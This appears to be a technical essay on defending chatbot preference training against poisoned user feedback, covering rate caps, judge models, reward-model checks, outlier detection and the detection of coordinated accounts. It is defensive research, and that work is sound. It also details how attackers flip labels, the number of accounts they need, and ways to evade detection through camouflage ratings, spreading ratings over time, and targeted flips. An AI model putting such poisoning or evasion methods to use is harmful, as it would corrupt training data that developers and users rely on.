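The cap also removes honest labels, mostly from very active users. For example, 10,000 honest accounts might submit 23,500 labels in total, with 9,000 accounts submitting one each, 900 submitting five each and 100 submitting 100 each.

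| Cap per account | Honest labels kept | Accounts needed for 200 poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23,500 (100%) | 1 |
| 20 | 15,500 (66%) | 10 |
| 5 | 14,000 (60%) | 40 |
| 1 | 10,000 (43%) | 200 |

In this example, most of the data loss comes from the first cap. Lowering the cap from 20 to five discards another 6% of the data but forces the attacker to find four times as many accounts, which makes it worthwhile. A gentler option is to give each further label from an account less weight. If each label counts half as much as the one before, the account's total weight never reaches two, however many labels it submits.

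Three details decide whether a cap works as intended:

- **The period it covers.** Meta's reward models train on all the batches collected so far. With a cap of five a month, one account could contribute 60 labels over a year, and four accounts would be enough for 200.
- **Whether it comes before or after sampling.** Suppose the company trains on a random tenth of its labels. If it applies the cap first, each account ends up with half a label on average and the attacker needs about 400 accounts. If it samples first, each account can submit 50 labels, have about five sampled and pass the cap, so about 40 accounts will do.
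- **Whether it also applies to topics.** On an obscure question with six honest labels, two accounts that each submit five would outnumber the honest users. A limit of one label per account per topic raises that to seven accounts. The clusters from the pruning step could serve as the topics.

Seven accounts is still not many. Attackers can get around caps by using more fake accounts, and Bursztein says that the widespread use of rate limits is a major reason for the black market in accounts and IP addresses. A minimum account age makes each fake account more expensive, but people will sell old accounts too. The main benefit of a cap may be that it forces an attacker to coordinate many accounts and hide that coordination.

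### Three ways to use the feedback

How much damage a poisoned label can do depends on what the developer uses it for.

A developer can **train on the raw label**, as Meta did with hearts. Cursor does something similar with users' responses to code. This costs little and preserves information that outsiders lack. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators following guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. They also found that new users whose share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, so the hearts may simply come from people who already liked the product. The drawback is that the developer gives up control of the label, and every filter has to work from indirect evidence that the label is dishonest.

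**Trusted annotators can relabel the conversation.** *CharacterFlywheel* gets most of its reward from annotators who see the character's description and the conversation, then rank alternative answers or rewrite bad ones. Google's reviewers likewise assess Gemini's answers and suggest better ones for training. An attacker can still choose which conversations the annotators see, but can no longer label the answers. This protection fails when annotators can't recognise the harm. For example, a reviewer who is not a programmer may well prefer tidy code that skips a security check.

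Relabelling limits how much feedback can be used and reduces privacy somewhat, because people have to read the chats. At two minutes per example, a million examples like those in Meta's hearts dataset would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year of work for 17 people. Relabelling also loses part of the user's own view, since an annotator doesn't know what the user wanted.

One annotator per item seems to be enough for training a reward model, which saves money, and extra annotators are more useful for the test set. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers, then trained one reward model on the unanimous pairs and another on a single randomly chosen judgement per pair. Both models matched about 71% of the labels in a unanimous test set, up from 67% before training. On a test set with single judgements, neither improved much on the untrained model's 59%. Meta warns that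 this result may not hold for factual questions, where agreement between annotators matters more than it does for how engaging a chat is.

**One option is to use feedback only to find failures.** The developer treats complaints as bug reports, investigates them, and writes new training data or tests. Meta did this kind of work when its model often answered Hindi speakers in English. It built training data from failures in live traffic and collected extra preference pairs, and the failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. A poisoned label used this way can only waste staff time or misdirect attention, although a large enough flood of complaints might persuade a team to "fix" a correct answer. The developer also loses most of the information in users' approval, along with any preference too slight for people to complain about.

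Meta's final choice falls between the first two methods. Meta trained models to predict users' reactions but found four biases in these signals. Three, already described, involve clarifying questions, goodbyes and types of chat. The fourth is that the models' predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the latest answer.

Meta's twelfth model had also just failed in a live test, where engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. It had beaten its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts according to the reward model, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Meta now treats such a gap between user and internal prompts as a warning. The gap might also reveal a broad campaign to skew feedback, since outsiders can't write the internal prompts, but a campaign about one company would barely change the average.

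Meta uses only two of the predicted reactions, a thumbs-up and another message from the user within ten minutes, and only to help select training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, and the one with the highest reward score enters the training set if that score is above a threshold. A user's label can then affect which of the model's own answers Meta trains on, but Meta doesn't train the model to keep finding new ways to earn a thumbs-up.

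Some independent evidence supports this choice. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) scored answers from Ash, a mental-health chatbot, by predicting how users would behave afterwards. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning to maximise the score, its answers grew from 116 to 253 words without saying much more. Using the same score to choose training pairs from the model's own answers mostly avoided this, although one variant collapsed into repeating a filler word. These results come from simulated users. Selection also offers less protection against an attack that makes an existing behaviour more common, because the candidates already include that behaviour.

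### What providers publish about screening

Providers have published very little about how they screen feedback for manipulation. EU rules now require a public summary of a model's training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions filters for personal information, quality, safety and illegal material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, describes filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking as ways to remove illegal content. Neither document mentions dishonest ratings, account limits or holding periods. Such defences may still exist, because the required form has a heading for illegal content but none for manipulation, and a company with good defences has reason not to describe them.

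## Checking the conversation and the label with classifiers and judge models

Suppose the chatbot gives two answers to the earlier question about cooked rice. One says the rice keeps for three or four days, the other says two weeks, and the user marks the second as better. Both answers are polite and on topic, and neither contains anything a content filter would flag. If the user had chosen the first answer, the same two texts would have made a good training example, so a filter that checks only the text can't separate the good example from the bad one.

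Whether the text is harmful or contrived is therefore a separate question from whether the label fits the answers.

| | Label fits | Label does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | User prefers "three or four days" | User prefers "two weeks" |
| Harmful request | User prefers the refusal | User prefers the harmful instructions |

A safety classifier separates the rows of this table. Deleting the whole bottom row also removes the examples that teach a model to refuse. Separating the columns is harder, because the filter must independently assess which answer is better.

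### Noise in honest feedback

Poisoned labels are hard to pick out partly because many honest labels also look wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compared prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints and random prompts, 1,000 of each from two public chat logs. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read them and found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing. In one log, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it to keep it going. Praise for harmful answers is therefore fairly common even without a poisoning campaign.

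Users also complain about good behaviour. *WildReward* (2026), which built a dataset of about 186,000 rated answers from real conversations, reports that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Correcting those labels, though there were few of them, improved the resulting reward model's safety scores. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found no clear link between refusals and complaints, but refusals made up less than 3% of the answers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

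With implicit feedback, the program that reads the user's reply adds its own errors. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were something else. Newer models probably do better. Training directly on the praise and complaints with KTO gave mixed results. On the harder of two benchmarks, one 7B model got worse with feedback from either log, while another improved a lot with one log and hardly at all with the other.

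### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier learns from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. It takes a prompt, an answer or both, and outputs a probability for each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The filter acts on anything with a probability above a threshold. It should also check the user's label, so that it removes a thumbs-up on a harmful answer but keeps a thumbs-down, which is useful feedback.

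These classifiers recognise only the harms they were built for. The closest test was on image generators. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the generators' preference data so that, for example, a request for a traffic accident produced blood and a request for a CEO produced a bald man. They then ran two safety classifiers on the poisoned models' output. One of them, Q16, stopped 149 of 159 bloody images but rejected 75% of all the accident images. The other stopped eight of the bloody images. On the five targets that were not inherently unsafe, such as the bald CEO, neither classifier lowered the attack's success rate by more than three percentage points. A chatbot that favours one small company is not inherently unsafe either, so a safety classifier would probably miss it too.

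Checking for contrived prompts may help more. A developer can ask a language model whether a prompt seems designed to draw out one particular claim, like the prompts Hillel and colleagues used to plant false facts. But honest users also write role-play, pose riddles and ask the model to pick between two statements, so the false-positive rate could be high.

Some pipelines already use a language model to discard useless feedback, which is a different task from catching poisoned feedback. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a model turn each user's comments into explicit rules, such as "use a non-technical style", and drops the conversations that yield none. This removes idle chatter, but a poisoned complaint that the rice answer should have said two weeks would pass easily because it yields a clear rule.

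### Judge models

A judge model repeats the user's comparison without seeing the user's label. The filter gives it the prompt and both answers in random order, because judges tend to favour the answer in one position. If the judge scores the answer the user rejected higher, the filter flags the label. For a thumbs-up on a single answer, the judge can score that answer alone, and the filter flags the thumbs-up if the score is low.

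Judge models are very good at picking the better answer when the two differ by one plain error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant small mistakes in strong answers to 500 hard prompts, such as naming the wrong programming library or reversing a condition in code. A judge model preferred the original answer to the damaged one in 97–99% of comparisons. A filter using this judge would have flagged nearly every label that favoured the damaged answer.

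The same researchers found that the judge did much worse on pairs of answers that differ in many places, as real pairs usually do. They had models rewrite faulty answers, once with the user's complaint and once without it, and looked at the cases where only the first rewrite fixed the problem. With planted faults, the judge chose the fixed answer 81% of the time when a small model wrote it, but only 55% when a large model did. With complaints from real chats, it did so 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one. The judge seemed to give too much weight to style. The real-chat figures are rough, because another model labeled which rewrites had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed with a human's only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 perfect agreement).

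*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested how well judges find bad labels. It used 348 pairs of English sentences, each with a label marking the acceptable sentence. Native speakers rejected 19 of the labels (5.5%). Language models that chose between the two sentences found only 9–20% of these bad labels, while a single human judge found 47%. With so few bad labels, the exact gap is uncertain. On a larger French set with 112 bad labels, the models found 38–46%. A filter that flagged nothing would be correct on about 94.5% of the English pairs, so a judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its value as a filter.

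Asking several judge models helps somewhat, because their label is more likely to match human judgment when they agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had three language models compare pairs of corrections to grammatical errors, then showed 100 of the pairs to people. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it 77% of the time when the models were unanimous and 58% of the time when they split.

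Judge models agree much more often when one answer is far better than the other. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), judge models from three companies agreed only moderately when ranking four answers to a prompt. But when GPT-4.1 ranked a biased answer first and an unbiased one last, the other two judges agreed on the order of those two answers more than 99% of the time. A filter that acts only when the gap between answers is wide would therefore probably make fewer mistakes, though three models can share a bias. Such a filter would miss poisoned labels on pairs of answers that look about equally good.

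A judge model also needs access to the relevant facts. If a user upvotes an answer saying that the S&P 500 fell 9% this morning, a judge without web access can't check whether it did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used both people and language models to label preference data, gave some of its models web search in the final stage. For poisoned claims about recent events, web search probably helps more than a stronger judge model would.

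### Reward models as a check on labels

A reward model can check labels with less compute. It scores both answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a probability for the recorded choice. The filter flags labels with a very low probability. If the threshold is 5%, the rejected answer must score at least 2.9 higher than the chosen one for the label to be flagged. The flipped rice label in the first section had a probability of 31%, so this filter would miss it. A higher threshold would catch more poisoned labels, but it would also flag labels from honest users whose tastes differ slightly from the average.

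The check can also flag honest users' labels if the reward model was trained on the data it is checking. For example, if an obscure question has 50 poisoned labels and six honest ones, a reward model that fits them fully gives the honest choice a probability of only 11%, which makes the honest labels look suspicious. Developers should train the checking model on other data, preferably labels from people they trust.

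Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. One method flags a label when GPT-4o disagrees with it. Another asks six public reward models to vote and flags the label when more than half disagree. Yeh and Li then either removed the flagged pairs or flipped their labels, trained an 8B Llama model with DPO on the result, and had a separate reward model score its answers. Higher is better:

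| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most reward models disagree: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs worked better than flipping their labels in every comparison here, and when the pairs were removed, voting worked better than a single judge. Flipping fails partly because many flagged pairs have a bad prompt or two bad answers, so neither order is right. When both answers were harmful, the single judge still had to pick one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance.

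I would not read the table as evidence about poisoned feedback, though.

The datasets contained ordinary noise and no planted attack. Nobody knows which of their labels are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not calculate detection or false-positive rates. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because it used one reward model to evaluate the work of six others.

A reward check can do harm, as an earlier experiment shows. *RLHFPoison* (2023) flipped labels so that a language model would learn to write longer answers, then tried dropping the 5% of examples with the highest training loss, meaning those whose labels the reward model scored as least likely. This weakened the attack but also made the language model more harmful, presumably because the filter removed some unusual examples that were teaching it to behave safely.

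### Word counts and outliers

Comparing word frequencies is the simplest way to check many labels at once. The developer counts how often each word or phrase appears in upvoted answers and in other answers on similar topics, then looks for large differences. Suppose a small company's name appears in 40 of 10,000 upvoted answers but only 4 of 10,000 others. That tenfold difference is worth investigating, though the company may just have launched a popular product. Meta found through this kind of comparison that answers containing "bye" drew twice as many hearts, and the cause was innocent.

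Chance produces false alarms too. If the developer tests 50,000 phrases, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the threshold by luck, about 50 will cross it. An attacker can also avoid using a fixed phrase. For both reasons, word counts are better for giving human reviewers a shortlist than for deleting labels automatically.

Outlier detection replaces words with the numbers a model computes internally when it reads an example. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) describes two versions in a study of poisoned code-completion models. *Activation clustering* sorts the examples into groups by these numbers, in the hope that poisoned ones will form a group of their own. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction $v$ along which the examples vary most, and gives example $i$ the score

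$$s_i = \langle h_i - \bar{h},\, v \rangle^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the example's list of numbers and $\bar{h}$ is the average list. The filter removes the examples with the highest scores. An *isolation forest* instead cuts the data at random points over and over, and flags examples that end up alone after only a few cuts.

All three look for unusual content, so they can't detect the wrong label on the rice question, which has the same embedding whichever answer the user preferred. A developer can instead subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred answer's, which gives a vector that reverses when the label is flipped. But on most topics, the vectors from honest preferences already point in many directions, so a reversed one wouldn't stand out.

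The measured results are poor. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), the filter had to remove 60% of the training data to catch 80% of the poison from one attack on a small code model. Duan and colleagues tested six outlier checks on BadReward, their attack on image models. The attacker makes tiny changes to a normal-looking image so that the model's image encoder encodes it as something else, such as a bald CEO, and submits it with a visibly worse image. Annotators honestly prefer the altered one.

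| Outlier check | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score of preferred image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward gap between the images | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Distance from average, preferred image | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Distance from average, difference between images | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, preferred image | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation forest, difference between images | 0.0% | 1.1% |

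Random guessing would catch 1% and 5%, so the isolation forest did worse than that. Even the 23.8% may overstate how well the check works, because the poisoned images came from one image generator and the clean ones from 18 others, and the check may have detected that difference instead of the poisoning. With 100 poisoned labels among 100,000, the better reward check would catch about nine of them and flag nearly 5,000 honest ones.

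BadReward is close to a worst case for these checks, since the labels are correct and the attacker has tuned the images against a known encoder. An attacker who can only rate a chat model's answers can't edit them, and has to give a label that someone else might recognise as wrong. BadReward's figures are a reason for caution about outlier scores in general, but they aren't an estimate for chat feedback. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied text and also concluded that detection was ineffective, because poisoned preferences are hard to tell from real ones.

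### Features inside a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for the reasons behind a reward model's scores. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to concepts a person can name, such as refusing a harmful request.

The method has four steps:

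1. Train a reward model on safety preferences (here, about 102,000 pairs), then train the autoencoder on its internal numbers.
2. For each of the 16,384 features, add up its activity in the preferred answers, $h_i^+$, and in the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and compute
$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$
where $C$ is the average total activity per feature and keeps rare features from getting extreme scores.
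3. Have GPT-4o rate the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and keep those with the top rating. This left 32.
4. Score each pair by how much more "safe" than "unsafe" activity the preferred answer has per token, minus the same figure for the rejected answer. Remove the pairs with the lowest scores.

For example, if the preferred answer scores 0.1 per token and the rejected one scores −0.2, the pair scores 0.3. If the label were flipped, the pair would score −0.3 and be among the first removed.

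Removing the lowest 4% of pairs modestly raised a 1B reward model's safety score, from 92.3 to 94.2, and a 3B model's, from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing pairs at random gave the smaller model scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so its 94.2 is only slightly above the range produced by chance. The experiment removed ordinary noise, but Shi and colleagues did not report how many planted labels the method would find.

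The same scores work better for attack than for defense. When the researchers flipped the 0.5% of labels that most strongly supported safety, about 510 pairs, the smaller model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while its chat score barely changed. Flipping the same number at random did no damage. Ordinary users don't have access to these scores, but an insider might. The result also shows that a filter's detection rate can be misleading, because a filter that catches 90% of poisoned labels may miss the few that do the most damage.

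### The objection about lost disagreement

If a filter deletes every label that its judge disputes, all the remaining labels agree with the judge, and the developer could have got them from the judge alone. Users still influence which questions appear in the training set, but not what the model learns about the answers.

This would be acceptable if disputed labels were mostly mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether they are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that answers rewritten using the user's complaint usually lost to answers written from scratch, which suggests that the complaints added little. But a reward model picked the winners, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such judges miss exactly the improvements only the user could have pointed out. Their experiments support this. One judge was right 88% of the time on problems the same model could fix without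 feedback, and 72% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback.

The earlier study's results support the same conclusion. Answers that used the complaint won 19% of comparisons when the reward model saw only the original request, and 48% when it also saw the complaint. Showing the judge the user's next message therefore seems worthwhile when the feedback is honest. But an attacker can also write a persuasive complaint, and the judge may then defer to it.

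Experts are likely to lose most from a strict filter, because their corrections involve knowledge the judge model lacks. Speakers of some dialects are also at risk. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found reward models that switched which of two answers they scored higher when the same text appeared in African American Language. A filter built on such a model could discard labels because of how people write. Exempting the dialect from checks isn't safe either. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, trained a small Llama model on data in which 1% of examples paired prompts in that dialect with toxic, stereotyped answers. The toxicity of the model's answers rose markedly for prompts in the dialect but changed little for prompts in standard English. The toxicity in the training answers was overt, so checking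 the answers could have caught them without penalising the dialect.

Many disputes have no right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement between raters can reflect ambiguity or different values as well as error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran an automatic error-finder on three preference datasets. The tool flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which were made by people, and 6% of those in UltraFeedback, which were made by a language model. People may well make more mistakes than models do, but two in five human choices probably weren't simply wrong.

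Deleting items that raters disagree on can also make training less effective. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling raters' disagreements about toxic answers. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, and majority voting reduced it by 0.158. Keeping only items with full consensus reduced it by 0.039, perhaps partly because less data remained.

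### Alternatives to deletion

The objection still applies if the judge corrects a disputed label instead of deleting it, because the judge's opinion then replaces the user's outright. The results from Yeh and Li suggest that the model usually ends up worse. Relabelling makes more sense where a clear rule exists, as in *WildReward*'s corrections for proper refusals.

Another option is to keep the disagreement between annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for storing each annotator's label separately. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. Keeping disagreement would protect minority labels equally well whether they are honest or poisoned, so it works best after a check for linked accounts.

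Down-weighting is a compromise in which a doubtful label stays in training but counts for less. One way to set the weight is Bayes' rule. If the developer thinks a fraction $q$ of labels are sound and the rest are reversed, and a reward model gives the recorded choice a probability $p$, the chance that the label is sound is

$$w = \frac{q\,p}{q\,p + (1-q)(1-p)}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, the flipped rice label ($p = 0.31$) keeps a weight of 0.80, and a label with $p = 0.05$ keeps 0.32. Mild disagreement therefore removes little of a label's weight, whether the label comes from an honest user or an attacker. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of a label with a much lower weight, about 0.037. The prompt had asked for a single number, and the preferred answer added pages of irrelevant text. An attacker would need about 27 such labels to equal one ordinary label, but a weight that low would also nearly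 delete the label of an expert with an unusual opinion.

Human review of disputed labels is the best answer to the objection, but it has limits. If the judge disputes 20% of 100,000 labels, reviewing those 20,000 at two minutes each takes about 670 hours. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tags each pair for how objective and how controversial it is. A developer could use such tags to reduce the work, sending only objective disputes to reviewers and leaving the labels on matters of taste unchanged. Reviewers also struggle with long technical answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up on large-scale human comparison of such answers because it was too difficult, so a reviewer may be no better than the judge at recognising that an expert is right.

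Reviewing a sample of the disputed labels takes less work than reviewing all of them, and can show where the judge is unreliable. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) had three language models relabel its data, then asked a person to check 500 of the disputed items. If more than half of the original labels in the sample were correct, the researchers restored the disputed items to the data. For user feedback, the developer should draw a separate sample for each language, dialect and specialist topic. Suppose users are right in 30% of 9,500 disputes in standard English and 80% of 500 disputes in a dialect. Users are then right in only 32.5% of all disputes, so the judge looks useful even though most of the dialect feedback it removes is correct.

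## Finding coordinated accounts from shared targets and timing

A judge model assesses one label at a time, so it is unlikely to catch a campaign in which each label is defensible. Suppose forty accounts each ask which accounting program suits a small shop, and each upvotes the answer that recommends the same little-known product. Any one of those users might honestly prefer that answer, but it is much less likely that forty strangers would ask about it within the same few hours and then all ask another question the following week that invites the same recommendation.

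Most research on *coordinated campaigns*, in which several accounts follow a common plan while appearing independent, comes from social networks. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so they treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. A single Twitter account changing its username is unremarkable, but 23 accounts in their data took the same username within five days, apparently to keep a persona in use after other users had reported it.

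There seems to be no published test of these methods on ratings from a private chatbot. The closest work studies vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena, where the comparisons are public. Estimates of how well the methods would work on a company's own feedback therefore rely on results from social networks and some arithmetic.

### From ratings to clusters

A graph, in this sense, is a set of points with links between some of them. Pacheco and colleagues build one in four steps, which carry over to ratings like this:

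1. Decide which actions would give a campaign away. For ratings, a natural choice is the topic, the direction of the label and the hour. Leave out accounts with too few ratings to compare.
2. Draw a graph with two kinds of points, accounts on one side and actions on the other. Link each account to everything it did, and give popular actions less weight, since it isn't suspicious when many people mention the same celebrity.
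3. Turn this into a graph of accounts only. Link two accounts if they have actions in common, with a stronger link for more overlap, and drop the weak links.
4. Look for groups of accounts with links among them, and have a person inspect each group.

A common measure of overlap in step 3 is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of actions two accounts share divided by the number of distinct actions either took. Two accounts with 20 ratings each, five of them shared, have a similarity of 5/35, or 0.14.

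The method can find coordinated accounts whether or not they are automated. Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and likely humans working together in the same campaigns. They recommend manual inspection because the method doesn't reveal what a group wants.

### How much overlap arises by chance

To choose a threshold for step 3, the developer has to know how often strangers overlap. Take 200,000 accounts that each submit 20 ratings in a month, spread evenly over 5,000 topics and 720 hours. That makes 3.6 million topic-hour cells. Any rating from one account has a 1 in 3.6 million chance of landing in the same cell as a given rating from another, and there are 20 × 20 such combinations, so two accounts share on average

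$$\lambda = \frac{20 \times 20}{3{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.00011$$

cells. With about 20 billion pairs of accounts, the expected number of pairs that share $k$ cells is roughly

$$2 \times 10^{10} \cdot \frac{\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

This gives about 2.2 million pairs with one shared cell, 123 with two and 0.005 with three. The formula runs slightly high, and an exact count gives 111 pairs with two and 0.003 with three. One shared cell is not evidence of coordination, two are weak evidence, and three should almost never happen by accident.

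A careless campaign might then add 40 accounts that each submit five ratings on one topic, all in the same five hours. Each of the 780 pairs of these accounts would share five cells, making the group obvious.

However, people don't spread their questions evenly. Suppose half of all ratings concern 100 popular topics, and two-thirds of them fall in a third of the hours, because most users are awake at the same time. The general formula replaces 1 in 3.6 million with the sum of the squared shares of all the cells, which changes the numbers a great deal.

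| What counts as a match | Pairs sharing two | Pairs sharing three | Pairs sharing four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic and hour, even spread | 123 | 0.005 | Almost none |
| Same topic and hour, uneven spread | 45,000 | 32 | 0.02 |
| Same topic and day, even spread | 71,000 | 63 | 0.04 |

If feedback is spread somewhat unevenly across cells, three shared cells are no longer enough to show that accounts are coordinated, and the developer has to require four. A wider time window has a similar effect.

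During a news event, honest users can exceed any fixed threshold for shared targets and timing. If 300 people follow an election count and each rates an answer about it in four successive hours, 44,850 pairs of honest users will match on target and hour four times. A viral post can produce even closer matches. When someone posts a riddle that the chatbot gets wrong, thousands of people may paste in identical words within an hour and press thumbs down on much the same answer, which makes them look more alike than the members of any careful campaign would.

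The popularity weights in step 2 are of limited help. A standard weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that took the action. A riddle that 2,000 of the 200,000 accounts rated gets a weight of 4.6, and an obscure topic that only 40 accounts rated gets 8.5. The riddle connects fifty times as many accounts but still gets more than half the weight. A better baseline keeps each hour's actual volume on each topic, shuffles which accounts submitted the ratings, and counts how much overlap remains. Even this baseline treats people as interchangeable, which is wrong for the 300 election followers, because anyone who asked at nine o'clock is much more likely to ask again at ten.

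A patient attacker can also stop synchronizing the ratings. If each of the 40 accounts spreads its five ratings at random over the month, the expected number of campaign pairs that share two topic-hours falls from 780 to about 0.5. Matching by day instead of by hour recovers about 140 campaign pairs, but they are mixed with 71,000 chance pairs. The campaign accounts still stand out as a group because each has about seven links, all to the other 39, while chance pairs give an average account less than one link. The last step therefore looks for clusters and not just for similar pairs.

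### Four methods from social networks

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduced SybilRank, the oldest of the four best-known methods. (A "Sybil" is one of many fake identities controlled by the same person.) It uses friendships and ignores actions. The method starts at accounts that staff have checked and takes a few steps, each to a randomly chosen friend. Fakes usually have few real friends, so these short walks seldom reach them. SybilRank divides each account's chance of a visit by its number of friends, then ranks all accounts by the result.

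On Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. Higher up the list, the share fell abruptly to around 50% and then 10%, because some fake accounts had befriended many real users. Íntegro, a later system, had up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti, according to Boshmaf (2016). Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, so a tenfold gain must refer to data on which SybilRank's precision was far below 90%.

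A chatbot has no friendship graph, so neither system can be applied to it directly, but SybilRank's ranked list can be. Its designers thought automatic verdicts produced too many false positives, so they gave Tuenti's staff the list to work through.

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) built *CopyCatch* for Facebook. It uses only who liked which page and when. It looks for groups of at least $n$ accounts that all liked the same $m$ or more pages, with the likes for each page falling within a short time window. A looser version lets each account miss a few of the pages. Each page has its own window, so waiting a month between pages doesn't help the attacker.

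The rule limits what a group can do together even when each member stays within its own limits. Take the example values given by Beutel and colleagues, 20 accounts, five pages and one week, and an attacker with $N'$ accounts who wants quick likes on $M'$ pages. Working through the pages one by one, the attacker can place at most

$$(m-1)N' + (n-1)M' - (n-1)(m-1)$$

likes without detection. For 1,000 accounts and 100 pages this is 5,824, instead of 100,000. Further likes have to arrive at a rate of fewer than 20 per page per week.

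Facebook's investigators checked 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand and found that all of them were deceitful. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In 13, a malicious browser extension had been clicking the like button from real people's accounts. The same method would presumably work on a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The attacker would then be using accounts with long, honest histories, which a minimum account age would not keep out.

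In tests with planted attacks on artificial data, CopyCatch caught nearly all the accounts in large attacks in one run and flagged no innocent ones. It had trouble with attacks barely large enough to meet its definition of an attack.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which extended the idea to actions that people can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. The system counts two actions as a match when they have the same target or come from the same IP address and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then computes the Jaccard similarity between accounts over a longer period, typically a week, links accounts above a threshold, and treats each connected group as a cluster. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook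 and Instagram. Facebook's other checks had missed about 1.9 million of these accounts. In hand-checked samples, at least 99% of the flagged accounts were malicious.

These numbers are impressive, but they don't include a detection rate because nobody knew how many accounts were malicious. Facebook also discarded every cluster below 200 accounts to limit false positives. That cutoff would miss a campaign against a chatbot that used 40 accounts, which could be enough to succeed.

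The SynchroTrap paper also proves an upper limit on the number of accounts that can act on one target without detection. If the detection period contains $w$ matching windows, the limit is $\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}$. For a week of one-hour windows, $w$ is 168 and the limit is about $2 \times 10^{49}$ accounts, which is too high to constrain an attacker in practice. The platform is protected instead because spreading actions out takes the attacker time and money.

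### What fraudsters can hide with ordinary activity

An attacker can easily lower the Jaccard similarity between coordinated accounts by adding unrelated ratings, which researchers call *camouflage*. Two accounts with the same five ratings and no others have a similarity of 1. If each adds ratings on 15 questions that the other hasn't rated, the similarity drops to 0.14, although the five poisoned ratings are still there.

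FRAUDAR, from Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, avoids the problem by measuring only the links between a group of accounts and the group's targets. Let $S$ be a set of accounts and targets together. Its density is

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)},$$

where the sum runs over every link between an account $i$ and a target $j$ in the set, and $d_j$ is the total number of accounts that acted on target $j$. Ratings outside the set don't enter the sum, and they don't change $d_j$ for the targets inside it, so camouflage can't lower the score. The algorithm starts with everything, repeatedly removes whichever account or target contributes least, and returns the densest set it met along the way. This set always has at least half the highest density possible.

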